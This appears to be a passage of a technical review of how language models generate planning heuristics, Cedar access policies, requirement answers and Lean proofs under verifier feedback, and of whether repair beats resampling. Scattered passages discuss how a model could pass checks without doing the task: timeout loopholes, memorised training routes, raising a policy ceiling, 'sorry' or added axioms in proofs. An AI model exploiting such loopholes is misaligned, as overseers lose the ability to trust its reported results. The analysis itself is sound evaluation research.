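Across the three runs, hill climbing made 2,700 attempts at test tasks. It reached the goal in about 1,870, ran out of time in about 830, and got stuck in only one, in Floortile. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the heuristics are "effectively direct" on the test tasks. The finished attempts support this well, but an attempt that timed out might have got stuck later. This uncertainty matters most in Sokoban, where no attempt got stuck but two thirds ran out of time. Hill climbing also follows a single path, while the direct property covers all improving paths, so solving a task doesn't prove that the heuristic is direct on it.

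Still, only one attempt in 2,700 got stuck, which is remarkable for heuristics that had passed checks only on much smaller tasks. This is probably mainly because the specification closely matches the intent. A heuristic that is direct on a task always leads hill climbing to that task's goal, however strange its values look, whereas the weak postcondition for the maximum accepted a wrong program. Writing such a heuristic is as hard as solving the task, so a candidate can't pass a complete check by doing something easier.

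The property leaves out speed and plan length. A function that searched the whole task internally and returned the exact distance to the goal would be direct but too slow for large tasks. Plan length matters less here because the study accepts any valid plan. The many timeouts show that speed is still a practical problem.

The checks cover only the training tasks, so a heuristic that stored a route for each of them would pass and then fail on other tasks. The model had little opportunity to write such a heuristic, because the prompts contain only the smallest and largest training tasks and those on which a candidate failed. A general rule was probably easier to write. For example, the repaired Blocksworld heuristic looks for cycles of blocks that obstruct each other, which cause the same problem with 400 blocks as with four.

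Gemini's training data may also have included these domains, since they are public benchmarks. Pereira and colleagues tested no other model, arguing that one is enough to compare the methods. But in Corrêa and colleagues' experiments, the number of test tasks solved with sample-and-select ranged from 214 to 373 out of 720, depending on the model. With a weaker model, the repair loop might need many more candidates or fail to find a direct heuristic.

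### Checks that run out of time

Even a moderately sized task can have exponentially many improving paths, so the verifier can't always follow them all. If it finds no counterexample within 30 seconds, it treats the heuristic as direct on that task. Under this rule, a function that never returned a value would pass every training task. The published repair prompt also mentions the 30-second limit.

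Pereira and colleagues identify no heuristic that benefited from the 30-second limit, by accident or by exploiting it, but they don't report how many checks timed out, so they can't rule it out. The evaluation time suggests that most checks finished. If the 10.75 minutes per domain include every check, then on average at most 21 checks per domain can have run for the full 30 seconds, although individual domains may have had more. The test results also make widespread exploitation unlikely, because a heuristic that passed only by being slow would have solved few of the larger tasks.

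### A proof that covers larger tasks

Pereira and his coauthors suggest, as future work, proving that a heuristic is direct for an entire domain. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) provides domain-wide proofs of a different property, admissibility. A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost, which ensures that the standard search method A* finds a plan of minimum cost. A coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes each heuristic in Lean together with a proof that it is admissible. The proof applies to tasks of any size in the domain that meet certain assumptions, which the planner checks before it uses the heuristic. The agent succeeded in the ten competition domains and in three new ones that were not public before the experiments. The assumptions excluded only three of the 1,170 test tasks.

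Admissibility captures much less of the intent than directness does, because a heuristic that always returns zero is admissible but gives the search no guidance. LeanPlan therefore also compares each heuristic with Scorpion, a leading planner for minimum-cost plans, on the training tasks. LeanPlan accepts a heuristic only if a search using it solves at least as many tasks as Scorpion and explores fewer states in total on the tasks both solve.

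The assumption checks also exposed an error in the competition's training set. One Floortile task listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it, so a second robot could move onto the same tile. The earlier study drew on the same training set, so its verifier presumably checked heuristics against this faulty task too. It could have correctly found a heuristic to be direct on that task, even though the task allowed moves the domain's designers never intended.

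## Access-control policies and questions about written requirements

The planning study's researchers chose one property and defined it once for every domain. But access rules differ between organizations and usually exist only as prose, so someone has to turn them into a specification before a verifier can check anything. AutoCedar, Vatsa and colleagues' system for access-control policies, uses a language model to write the specification too, and a person then approves it.

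### Floors, ceilings and the approved plan

AutoCedar writes policies in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services. A request consists of a user, an action, a resource and any relevant circumstances, such as the time of day. A Cedar policy allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does.

For a given action, let P be the set of requests that the policy allows. A floor F is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling C is a set that its permissions must not go beyond:

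F ⊆ P ⊆ C

The solver looks for a request in the floor F that the policy denies, or a request outside the ceiling C that it allows. The specification needs both bounds, because a policy could satisfy any ceiling by denying everything, or any floor by allowing everything. AutoCedar also uses liveness checks, which require the policy to allow at least one request of a certain kind, so that it doesn't completely block a workflow the organization needs.

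If F and C are the same set, only one set of permissions can pass. If C is larger, the policy can allow or deny each request that is in C but not in F and still pass.

The specification, which Vatsa and colleagues call the plan, consists of small statements called atoms. Each atom comes from a particular passage in the requirements and is written in both plain English and formal code. Some atoms define the vocabulary (the schema), such as the types of user and the attributes of a document. Others state the floors, ceilings and liveness checks. An atom enters the plan only if software confirms that the formal version is well formed and the reviewer accepts the English version.

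The software also rejects any atom that matches no possible request. It rejects a floor that extends beyond the ceiling for the same action, since no policy could satisfy both the floor and the ceiling. If an atom refers to an attribute that the vocabulary lacks, the system repairs the vocabulary before it shows the atom to the reviewer.

Once the reviewer approves the plan, it stays fixed while the model searches for a policy. Otherwise, a model that kept exceeding a ceiling could raise it, and the plan in force would no longer be the one the reviewer approved. Messages to the model may contain a condensed selection of the verifier's evidence, but they can't add or change a requirement.

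*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that works without such a plan. It writes Cedar policies from an AI agent's instructions and checks them for syntax errors, schema mismatches and logical contradictions. A consistent policy that permits too much would pass these checks.

### From a counterexample to an instruction

Vatsa and colleagues illustrate their feedback with a policy under which a producer must not download a track that is under embargo. Simplified Cedar rules for this might look as follows:

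```
permit (principal in Role::"producer",
        action == Action::"download", resource);
forbid (principal, action == Action::"download", resource)
when { resource.embargoed };
```

To create a failure, they removed the forbid rule by hand. The solver then found a request that the policy allows but the ceiling excludes, in which a producer downloads an embargoed track.

The request alone doesn't determine the repair. If it had come from a failed floor, the policy would be wrong to deny it and would need loosening instead of tightening. AutoCedar therefore bases its instruction to the model on the type of check that failed. The instruction is to tighten the policy after a broken ceiling, loosen it after a broken floor, and expand it after a failed liveness check. In the embargo case, the model receives the instruction to tighten, along with the request, the approved ceiling and evidence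 about which part of the policy is at fault.

Even with the right direction, a model can overshoot. For example, it might forbid producers to download anything. The ceiling then holds, but a floor that requires letting them download released tracks fails. Adding a permit rule can't help, because a forbid rule overrides every permit rule. If the model then deletes the forbid rule, the embargo failure returns. AutoCedar detects such cycles by keeping a fingerprint of each candidate and a record of the checks it failed. When the same candidates or failures recur, the next message identifies the floor and ceiling the model is alternating between. This may prompt the model to try a different structure, but it can still repeat old candidates, which a constraint solver would rule out.

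### How much the directed feedback helped

Vatsa and colleagues measured the effect of the feedback by running GPT-5.5, at its low reasoning setting, on 100 tasks from their benchmark under four conditions. In every condition, the model received the approved vocabulary and the requirements in prose.

| Additional information | Attempts | Tasks solved | Mean violations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 85 | 15.58 |
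| The plan | 1 | 84 | 0.27 |
| The plan and raw verifier feedback | up to 20 | 94 | 0.10 |
| The plan and directed feedback | up to 20 | 100 | 0.00 |

Giving the model the plan did not help it solve more tasks in one attempt, but its failed policies came much closer to passing. The size of that improvement is hard to interpret because an average of 15.58 violations over 100 tasks means about 104 for each of the 15 failures, while the benchmark's tasks average roughly two dozen checks. A few very large tasks, or a penalty for policies that don't compile, may account for much of the difference.

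The rise from 84 to 94 combines the effect of feedback with that of up to 19 extra attempts, and the experiment has no resampling baseline to separate the two. The comparison between raw and directed feedback is cleaner, because both loops had the same verifier, plan and budget, and they cost almost the same ($5.73 and $5.83 in total). Directed feedback solved all six tasks that raw feedback failed. If the two kinds of feedback were equally good, one of them would win all six only about 3% of the time. The result is probably real, but it rests on six tasks and doesn't show whether the direction, the history or the other hints made the difference.

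The loop matters more for a weaker model. With the vocabulary but neither the plan nor the loop, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote policies that met every check on only 3 of the benchmark's 221 tasks, while GPT-5.5 did so on 176. With AutoCedar, both models solved all 221, Haiku after an average of 2.5 attempts and GPT-5.5 after 1.7.

### Accepted policies that are still wrong

The perfect score shows that the loop can find policies that satisfy a plan. It provides little evidence about whether the plans are right, because the benchmark supplies them along with the tasks.

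Vatsa and colleagues tested correctness on 200 separate cases with independent reference policies. AutoCedar's policy matched the reference in 178 of them, compared with 132 for direct generation by a language model. Three runs did not finish, leaving 19 mismatches. All 19 came from the plan (16 from a floor, 2 from a ceiling and 1 from both). A policy that violated its plan could not have caused any of them, because the system returns a policy only after it passes every check.

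About one in ten accepted policies (19 of 197) was therefore a false acceptance. All of these cases can be explained without exploitation by the model, which did what the plan required.

A wrong floor can cause errors in two ways. If it omits a request that users need, the policy may deny that request and still pass the check. If it includes a request that the organization wants to deny, the verifier rejects every correct policy, and the system tells the model to loosen it. More precise feedback then only leads the model to the wrong policy sooner.

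A smaller test gave a more favorable result. Vatsa and colleagues wrote 182 concrete requests for three systems with published requirements (healthcare, course registration and conference management) and worked out the right decision for each from those requirements. AutoCedar's policies decided all 182 correctly. But the researchers included only requests that the requirements settled, and wrote them in AutoCedar's own vocabulary, so the test left out many of the places where a plan is most likely to go wrong.

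### Questions about a dialysis machine

A second experiment varies the feedback more finely, though on a simpler task than writing a policy. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) used a language model to translate 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis (blood-cleaning) machine into one set of logical formulas. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what the machine must do in particular situations and checked its answers against the formulas with an SMT solver.

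In one question, the dialysis fluid reaches 43 °C while the machine starts up. The correct answer is to disconnect the filter from the fluid, activate bypass mode and trigger an alarm. The model answers in JSON, marking each action in a given list as true or false. Of the 65 questions, 29 depend on a single requirement, 15 depend on several, and 21 have no mandatory action.

After a rejection, the model had up to five more attempts. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

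| Feedback after a rejection | Right at first | Right at the end | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 36 (55.4%) | 4 of 33 |
| A generic rejection | 35 | 38 (58.5%) | 3 of 30 |
| The violated requirements | 30 | 52 (80.0%) | 22 of 35 |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 30 | 64 (98.5%) | 34 of 35 |

Hall and Eiers report a repair rate of 59.4% when the feedback named the violated requirements, but their other figures give 22 repairs out of 35 wrong answers, or 62.9%. A rate of 59.4% would fit 33 correct first answers and 19 repairs out of 32 wrong ones. Either way, the model repaired about three fifths of its wrong answers.

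The opening prompt was the same in all four conditions, yet the number of correct first answers varied from 30 to 35. That variation is much larger than the final two-question difference between no feedback and a generic rejection, but smaller than the 12-question gap between the last two conditions.

### What a rejection reveals

When each action's answer is true or false, a rejection can reveal a lot. If the list has only one action, a rejection leaves only the opposite value, which must be correct. Two actions have four possible answers, so five further attempts are more than enough to try the rest. With three actions, six different answers would cover six of the eight possibilities. Guessing works less well on the hardest questions, one of which has five mandatory actions and so at least 32 possible answers.

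The model still repaired only 3 of 30 answers after a generic rejection, probably because the prompt didn't include the rejected answer. Each attempt started from a new prompt, and the published repair template states that the previous response was wrong but has no place to include it. Hall and Eiers also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, so the model would tend to repeat itself. The condition without feedback sends the same prompt again with almost no randomness, so it is not a useful resampling baseline.

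The opening prompt already contained all the requirements relevant to the question, so the message only identified which ones the answer had violated. That was enough to repair 22 answers, which is good evidence that locating an error can help even when it adds no facts.

The counterexample goes further and nearly gives the answer. It lists values for the machine's state, and the message adds a line for each value that conflicts with the model's previous answer. If the model answered that no alarm is needed and a line shows the alarm as active, the model only has to change false to true.

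Hall and Eiers conclude that the counterexample, rather than solver feedback in general, drives repair. The data support this conclusion for this answer format. But the 98.5% figure mostly measures how well a model applies a correction it has been given. In program synthesis, a model given a counterexample still has to find a change that works on that input and on all the others, so we shouldn't expect the same gain.

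### When the formulas misstate the requirements

Hall and Eiers count an answer as correct if the solver accepts it, so their accuracy figures depend on the formulas that the language model wrote. Let M stand for those formulas, s for the situation in the question and a for the answer. The solver looks for a machine state that satisfies

M ∧ s ∧ ¬a

and accepts the answer if there is none. This check has a weakness when s contradicts M. No state can then satisfy the formula, whatever the answer is, so the solver accepts every answer.

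Two of the dialysis requirements create such a case. One requires the machine to enter bypass mode when the fluid's conductivity leaves the permitted range. Another requires the conductivity to be between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm. An engineer would read the second as a requirement for normal operation, but in M it becomes a fact that holds in every state. A question about fluid at 17 mS/cm would then describe an impossible situation, and "no mandatory action" would pass. The paper's audit flagged the bypass requirement as redundant for this reason, and the paper recommends that an engineer inspect such cases.

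To test the translation, Hall and Eiers had the formulas translated back into English and then into formulas again. All 64 resulting formulas were logically equivalent to the originals. This shows that the translation is stable, but a misreading can pass this test, because the English made from a wrong formula describes that wrong formula. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that none of their tests directly measures faithfulness to the intent.

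Their test for ambiguity addresses the problem more directly. The model translates each requirement five times, and the solver checks whether the versions agree. The test flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. One pair permits 0.2 mL of air in the blood line for flows "of 0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL for flows "of 200 to 400 mL/min", so the limit at exactly 200 mL/min is unclear. The model then used the solver's examples of disagreement to rewrite the flagged requirements until all its translations agreed.

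Agreement doesn't guarantee that the rewritten requirement means the same as the original. One requirement said that a pump delivers anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version says "at exactly the set rate", which drops the option of a set volume. The procedure still counts this requirement as resolved. It shows the final text to the user, who would have to notice the omission.

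### How well people review specifications

Both systems therefore rely on a person to catch errors in the specification. If a reviewer approves a wrong atom in AutoCedar, no later check will detect the error, because every later check tests against the approved plan. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge this limit and did not evaluate the review step. They asked 14 people which of two policies better handled particular requests, and the participants chose AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers, but comparing finished policies is a different task from spotting a wrong atom before any policy exists.

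Studies of similar tasks are discouraging. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with postconditions written by a language model. They judged 74% of the correct postconditions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. For example, one function returned the elements common to two lists, without duplicates. Its incorrect postcondition looked plausible but required the result to keep duplicates from the first list, so it failed on correct results.

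*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found a similar bias toward approval. In the study, 62 people judged whether logical constraints would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a simulated game of capture the flag. Average accuracy was 45%, and participants did worse on invalid specifications than on valid ones.

AutoCedar tries to make review easier by showing people short English statements instead of code. But the verifier enforces the formal version, which may differ from the English. The software checks that the formal version is well formed, and the reviewer checks that the English matches the intent, but neither checks that the two versions mean the same thing. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, English explanations gave no overall benefit. Poor explanations made participants less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than they were with no explanation.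 Those participants could compare the explanation with the code, which AutoCedar does not show its reviewers.

### Review by a language model

A language model can compare the English with the formal version, but it also makes mistakes. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged specifications it had written for programming problems. It accepted 49 of the 191 (about a quarter) that concrete tests had shown to be wrong.

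Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, suspected that reading the requirement first biases a judge toward finding that the specification matches it. In their method, one model translates the formal specification into English without seeing the requirement, and another compares that translation with the requirement. They tested it on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. The pairs include Dafny specifications that contain deliberate errors but still pass verification, a problem that also affects verified programs more generally. Each method's score is the average of the share of faithful specifications it accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects. A single judge that saw both texts scored 79.6% to 84.0%, depending on the language, and the two-step method scored 87.9% to 93.1%.

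The evidence for their explanation is mixed. When the translating model could see the requirement, the judge caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer wrong specifications, as they had predicted. But most of the method's advantage came from accepting more faithful specifications. In Lean, the method caught 88.4% of errors, while a single call to a judge with the same list of harmless rewrites caught 95.9%. In a version where the judge also saw the formal text, the strongest judge tested gained almost nothing over the single call, so the method's advantage may shrink as models improve.

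### Reviewing concrete requests

People may find concrete cases easier to judge than general statements. *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026) describes a tool that generates short scenarios near the boundaries of a user's policy. One participant had allowed access to "friends". After seeing a scenario in which a friend of a friend tried to open a document, the participant limited access to approved friends on an explicit list. Another added an exception after a scenario about a guest who needed Wi-Fi a minute before the permitted time. Five participants made no changes because the scenarios confirmed what they had intended. These reports of people revising their own policies don't show how many errors remained.

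AutoCedar can already show a reviewer a request that two formal versions of the same statement treat differently, and the reviewer then chooses the outcome. This comparison can't reveal an error that both versions share. The system could also show requests that an approved floor forces the policy to allow, or similar requests just outside the floor. Reviewing these would be a sensible use of time, since floors were involved in 17 of the 19 mismatches.

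## Repairing a failed attempt compared with starting afresh

A repair loop spends its budget on attempts that build on earlier failures. The same budget could go to resampling, which means asking the generator for fresh attempts without showing it the failed ones. Resampling is hard to beat because small chances add up. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

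1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 2% of independent attempts has about a 73% chance of solving the task within 64 attempts, using only the verifier's pass/fail result. If a repair loop also reaches 73% after 64 rounds, the counterexamples have not helped. None of the experiments on regexes, planning heuristics and access policies included this baseline in a usable form.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) questioned the value of repair in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* After accounting for the compute that repair uses, they found that letting a model fix its own code brought modest gains, which varied between benchmarks and models, and that independent samples could often match them. *Baldur* (First, Rabe and colleagues, 2023) reported that error messages were crucial for repairing proofs. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) tried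 to explain how both findings could be right.

### Taking a repair prompt apart

A typical repair prompt contains an instruction to try again, a notice that the last attempt failed, the failed attempt itself and the verifier's error message. A gain or a loss could come from any of these. Li and Li varied them separately, using Lean theorems from MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, with its thinking mode disabled, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model specialized in Lean proofs. Both models' weights stayed fixed throughout.

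The researchers used 167 problems that Qwen rarely solves, and tested DeepSeek-Prover on 137 of them. For each problem, they chose one failed proof by the model being tested, along with Lean's error message, and kept them fixed. The model then made four independent attempts at each problem with each version of the prompt, and a problem counts as solved if Lean accepts at least one of the four.

A Lean error message reports where and why a proof step failed, but it is not strictly a counterexample because it gives no concrete input or state. ExVerus, a system for Rust proofs, is designed to supply these. The Lean message provides information about the failed attempt, and sometimes about which names exist in Lean's library, but it adds nothing about the target because every prompt already contains the full theorem statement.

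Text that looks like feedback might help or hurt regardless of its content, so the experiment includes placebos. In some versions, the researchers replaced the real error message with one from a different problem, either drawn at random or matched by error type and approximate length. In another version, they replaced the model's failed proof with a failed proof of a different theorem.

| Prompt, in addition to the theorem | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
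|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 29 |
| Instruction | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the error message | 41 | 30 |
| The same, with a random wrong message | 39 | 32 |
| The same, with a matched wrong message | 47 | 32 |
| Instruction, notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the error message | 40 | 12 |
| The same, with a random wrong message | 26 | 16 |
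| The same, with a matched wrong message | 27 | 12 |
| Instruction, notice and another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

Thirty of the problems use a notation that the current version of Lean's library no longer accepts, so every attempt at them failed. Leaving them out changes none of the conclusions.

False acceptance is unlikely in this experiment. The verifier rebuilds each proof from the original theorem statement, so a model can't weaken the theorem. The verifier also rejects proofs that depend on "sorry". A text search of all 7,217 accepted proofs found no added axioms or other common ways around the check.

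Qwen solved 45 problems with the instruction alone and 40 with the failed proof and its error message. This difference is too small to show that repair is worse (95% interval −8.4 to +2.4 percentage points). The results for individual attempts were even closer, with 110 accepted proofs out of 668 for the instruction and 106 for repair. DeepSeek-Prover clearly did worse with repair, solving 12 problems compared with 34 by retrying, a difference of 16.1 points (interval 10.2 to 22.6).

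The measured benefit of repair depends heavily on the baseline. Adding the five words "Produce a correct, complete proof" to the bare theorem raised Qwen's score from 15 problems to 45, while feedback raised it to 40. A study that compared repair only with the bare theorem would have shown a gain of 25 problems from feedback. Qwen also solved 46 problems with the failure notice alone, but only 33 with the notice and the instruction together. Random words placed before the instruction gave scores between 42 and 49. Given this variation, a difference of a few problems between two prompts is weak evidence that one is better.

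### The cost of seeing the failed proof

Adding the model's own failed proof to the instruction and notice cut the number of solved problems from 33 to 18 for Qwen and from 35 to 14 for DeepSeek-Prover. In the preregistered analysis, Qwen's drop narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.055). The comparison with another theorem's failed proof is more convincing. When that proof replaced the model's own, Qwen solved 42 problems and DeepSeek-Prover solved 33. Extra length and the mere presence of faulty Lean code therefore can't explain the harm, which comes from something about the model's own attempt at the theorem.

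Copying is a likely explanation. When the prompt included the model's own failed proof, Qwen reproduced that proof exactly, apart from comments and spacing, in 16.6% of attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. When the prompt included the unrelated proof instead, they reproduced their own earlier proof in 0.6% and 1.6% of attempts, respectively. Lean had already rejected these proofs, so each copy wasted an attempt.

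Exact copies don't account for the whole drop in accepted proofs. Across all attempts, showing Qwen its failed proof reduced the number of accepted proofs from 81 to 36. If the only effect of exact copying had been to use up one attempt in six, about 68 would have remained. The same rough calculation for DeepSeek-Prover gives a drop from 92 accepted proofs to about 36, but the actual number was 25. Near copies that keep the same flawed idea may explain some of the rest, since they also became much more common. Li and Li say they have not shown that copying caused the lower success rate.

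### What the error message repairs

When Qwen's prompt included its failed proof, adding the right error message raised the number of solved problems from 18 to 40, while wrong messages raised it only to 26 or 27. The right message's advantage over the matched wrong message was 7.8 percentage points (interval 1.8 to 13.8), so the content of the message matters, not just its form. The right message did not help DeepSeek-Prover.

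Without the failed proof, the right message was no better than a wrong one for either model, because the message describes a proof that the model can't see. This also explains how the findings of Olausson's group and the Baldur paper could both be right. An experiment that always shows the failed attempt will find that error messages help a model like Qwen. In Li and Li's experiment, however, the messages only brought Qwen's performance back to about what it would have been if it had never seen the attempt.

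Much of Qwen's recovery came from correcting outdated syntax. In its fixed set of failed proofs, 50 used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version of the language, which Lean 4 rejects. In 48 of these, the error message flagged the old keyword "begin". Seeing such a proof led Qwen to write more Lean 3, and the error message corrected this. On these 50 problems, adding the message raised the number solved from 8 to 25. On the other 117, the number rose from 10 to 15, which could be chance. Even on the 50, Qwen did better with the instruction alone, solving 31.

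DeepSeek-Prover had a different problem with names. In 18 of its fixed failures, the message flagged a name as unknown. All 18 names were valid in the 2024 version of Lean's mathematics library, which has since changed them. For a model trained on the old version, the message shows that the name is wrong but doesn't give the new one. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-Prover made so little use of the feedback, although most of its fixed failures had other causes.

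### Sixty-four attempts and equal token budgets

Because one round of repair might be too short a test, Li and Li also ran loops of up to 64 attempts, ten times per problem, on 11 problems for each model. The prompt contained as much recent history as would fit, which in the later rounds was about seven failed attempts for Qwen and 18 for DeepSeek-Prover. For resampling, they drew 640 independent attempts per problem and used them to estimate the chance of success within 64 attempts. The table gives the share of runs that ended with an accepted proof.

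| History in the prompt | Qwen | DeepSeek-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| None (resampling) | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and their error messages | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and matched wrong messages | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| Error messages only | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Matched wrong messages only | 57.3% | 81.8% |

Full repair trailed resampling by 18.3 points on Qwen, but with only 11 problems the interval is wide (−41.8 to +5.3) and includes zero. On DeepSeek-Prover, it trailed by 50.7 points (interval 34.5 to 66.4). When the failed proofs were in the prompt, the right error messages again helped Qwen, by 23.6 points over matched wrong ones (interval 12.7 to 35.5). The old Lean syntax caused fewer than 1% of the failures in these loops, so it can't explain this gain.

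DeepSeek-Prover's high score when given only wrong messages is probably noise. It does not differ significantly from the score with correct messages in an exact test, so it is not good evidence that false feedback helps a model.

After four attempts, Qwen's repair loop had solved about 25% of its runs, compared with 24% for resampling, but it later fell behind, apparently because it kept repeating its earlier proofs. When the loop was shown both its failed proofs and the error messages, 66% of its attempts were exact copies of an earlier proof. The figure was 74% with failed proofs alone and zero with error messages alone. These rates give extra weight to long, unsuccessful runs, but they still indicate that the loop largely stopped trying new proofs when shown its failed ones.

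Comparing the methods at equal numbers of attempts also favors repair, because the history makes every repair prompt long. A repair attempt on Qwen uses about 9,100 input tokens on average, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. When each method was limited to 200,000 tokens in total, repair trailed fresh attempts by 25.9 points on Qwen (interval 2.4 to 50.4) and by 73.5 points on DeepSeek-Prover (53.5 to 89.8). An exact test of the Qwen difference was less conclusive (p = 0.066).

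Counting only the tokens that the model writes favors repair most. At 20,000 written tokens, Qwen's repair loop was about level with resampling, at −0.4 points (−19.2 to +17.7). At 5,000, DeepSeek-Prover's still trailed resampling by 28.2 points (15.2 to 43.0). Reading a token usually costs less than writing one, so a fair measure lies between the two ways of counting, and repair had no advantage under either.

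### Failed tests shown to small code models

Lean's messages contain no facts about the target, so proofs may be an unfavorable case for feedback. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) applies a similar decomposition to Python programs, where the feedback consists of genuine counterexamples. The three frozen models were very small, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two standard sets of short programming problems with extended tests.

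The study used 290 task-model pairs in which all eight earlier attempts had failed the public tests. Each condition then allowed four new programs per pair. The feedback listed up to six public tests that the earlier program had failed, each with its input and expected output. The placebo replaced these tests with the same number of generic remarks about requirements. A program counted as a success only if it passed the public tests and a second set that never appeared in any prompt.

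| Prompt, in addition to the task | Solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| Instruction to correct the failure | 23 |
| Instruction and failed program | 8 |
| The same, with generic remarks | 11 |
| The same, with the failed tests | 26 |
| Failed tests only | 15 |

The pattern is close to Qwen's. Adding the failed program hurts, real feedback beats the placebo by 15, and the complete repair prompt does about as well as resampling. İşcan included the instruction-only condition to test whether being told of a failure does harm by itself. It made no detectable difference, so the remaining possible causes are the failed program itself and the added prompt length. The Lean experiment with an unrelated proof is evidence against length as the explanation, at least for those models.

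The tie at 26 does not show that the two methods are equally good. Only six pairs were solved by both methods, and the interval for the difference extends about 4.4 percentage points in either direction, which is large compared with success rates of 9%. The advantage over the placebo is also less certain than its p-value of 0.004 suggests. It reversed in a separate sample of 60 pairs, where one pair was solved only with the real tests and three only with the placebo. These counts don't support the main result, though they are too small to refute it.

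Surprisingly, the failed tests alone did worse than no feedback, even though they correctly show what the program should do. Perhaps models of this size can't use that information well. The task descriptions may also have already specified most of what the tests showed, whereas Liu and colleagues' model had to learn a regex from labeled strings.

The second set of tests also gives a rough measure of false acceptance. Resampling produced a program that passed the public tests for 42 pairs, but for 16 of these, no program passed both sets. With the failed program and failed tests in the prompt, the figures were 35 and 9. So showing the models some of the public tests did not visibly push them toward programs that fit only those tests, although there was little opportunity for this with four attempts and such weak models.

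The evidence that repair does best when the failed program is nearly right is weak. Where the earlier program had passed at least a third of the public tests, repair solved ten more pairs than resampling, but İşcan noticed this pattern only after the fact. In follow-up experiments on such cases, the two most promising kinds of feedback did no better than their placebos.

### Explaining the fault or naming the alternatives

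Feedback can also explain a failure instead of just showing it. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Arbiter, to judge programs written for programming contests. Arbiter reads the problem and the program, can run its own tests, and returns a verdict and a written diagnosis. If it flags a possible fault that some input could trigger, it also returns a short script that prints such an input.

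One of the programs Arbiter examined passed all the official tests but was still wrong. The task was to construct an array whose sections have given minimum values. The program used zero to mean "no minimum given", although zero is also a permitted minimum. Arbiter's counterexample required a single-element array with a minimum of zero, and the program wrongly reported that no solution exists. The counterexample proves that the program fails, while the diagnosis also identifies the two meanings of zero as the cause, which a programmer could use to start fixing the code.

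In their repair experiment, Deng and colleagues had two models revise programs for 30 contest problems, with up to eight revisions each. The models received a verdict with either a diagnosis or a counterexample script. The diagnosis led to higher scores in ten of twelve settings. On the hardest problems, with eight submissions allowed, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B averaged 39.1 points out of 100 with the diagnosis and 35.8 with the script. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 20.1 and 13.4, respectively. Adding the script to the diagnosis brought no consistent benefit.

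This result is weaker evidence against counterexamples than it looks. Arbiter supplied a script in only 27% of its reviews of GPT-OSS's programs and 51% of its reviews of Qwen's, so even in the condition with scripts, the model often received only a verdict. The script also gives no expected output, so the model has to read the script's source code to work out what input it prints, and then work out the correct output. A plain counterexample that states both the input and the expected output, like those in the regex studies, might have worked better.

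Arbiter's diagnoses are not formally checked, so they can be wrong. Three competitive programmers examined 400 of them and judged 83% correct. Of those that correctly described a bug, 82% identified the code responsible and 54% also indicated a fix. Arbiter's verdicts can also be wrong, and they determine when the loop stops if only one program may be submitted to the official judge. Arbiter accepted 9.7% of GPT-OSS's incorrect programs and 2.7% of Qwen's. The comparison ranks kinds of feedback but does not show that any of them beats resampling, because it does not include fresh attempts or equalize the amount of computation.

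*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) describes a simpler experiment that separates the parts of a feedback message more cleanly. Two models played 50 small text adventures generated by the program TextWorld. In each game, a model has four tries to submit a plan of up to four commands, and the game rejects the plan at the first impossible command.

In one game, the plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The basic feedback was only that this command was not allowed. A second version included the command and its position in the plan. Two more versions also listed as many as 12 commands that were possible at that point, one in plain prose and the other as a structured record.

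| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Position and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Both, with possible commands, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Both, with possible commands, as a record | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Locating the error hardly helped, while listing the alternatives added 36 points for Qwen (interval 20 to 52) and 40 for Llama (26 to 54). The format made no real difference. In the spork game, the list included the winning move, which was to take the spork from the chest.

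Locating the fault did help in Hall and Eiers's dialysis study, but there the prompt already contained the information the model needed. The game's first prompt did not include the state of the chest in the next room. DeepSeek-Prover's renamed lemmas resemble the game, since an error message about an unknown name shows where the fault is but doesn't give the new name.

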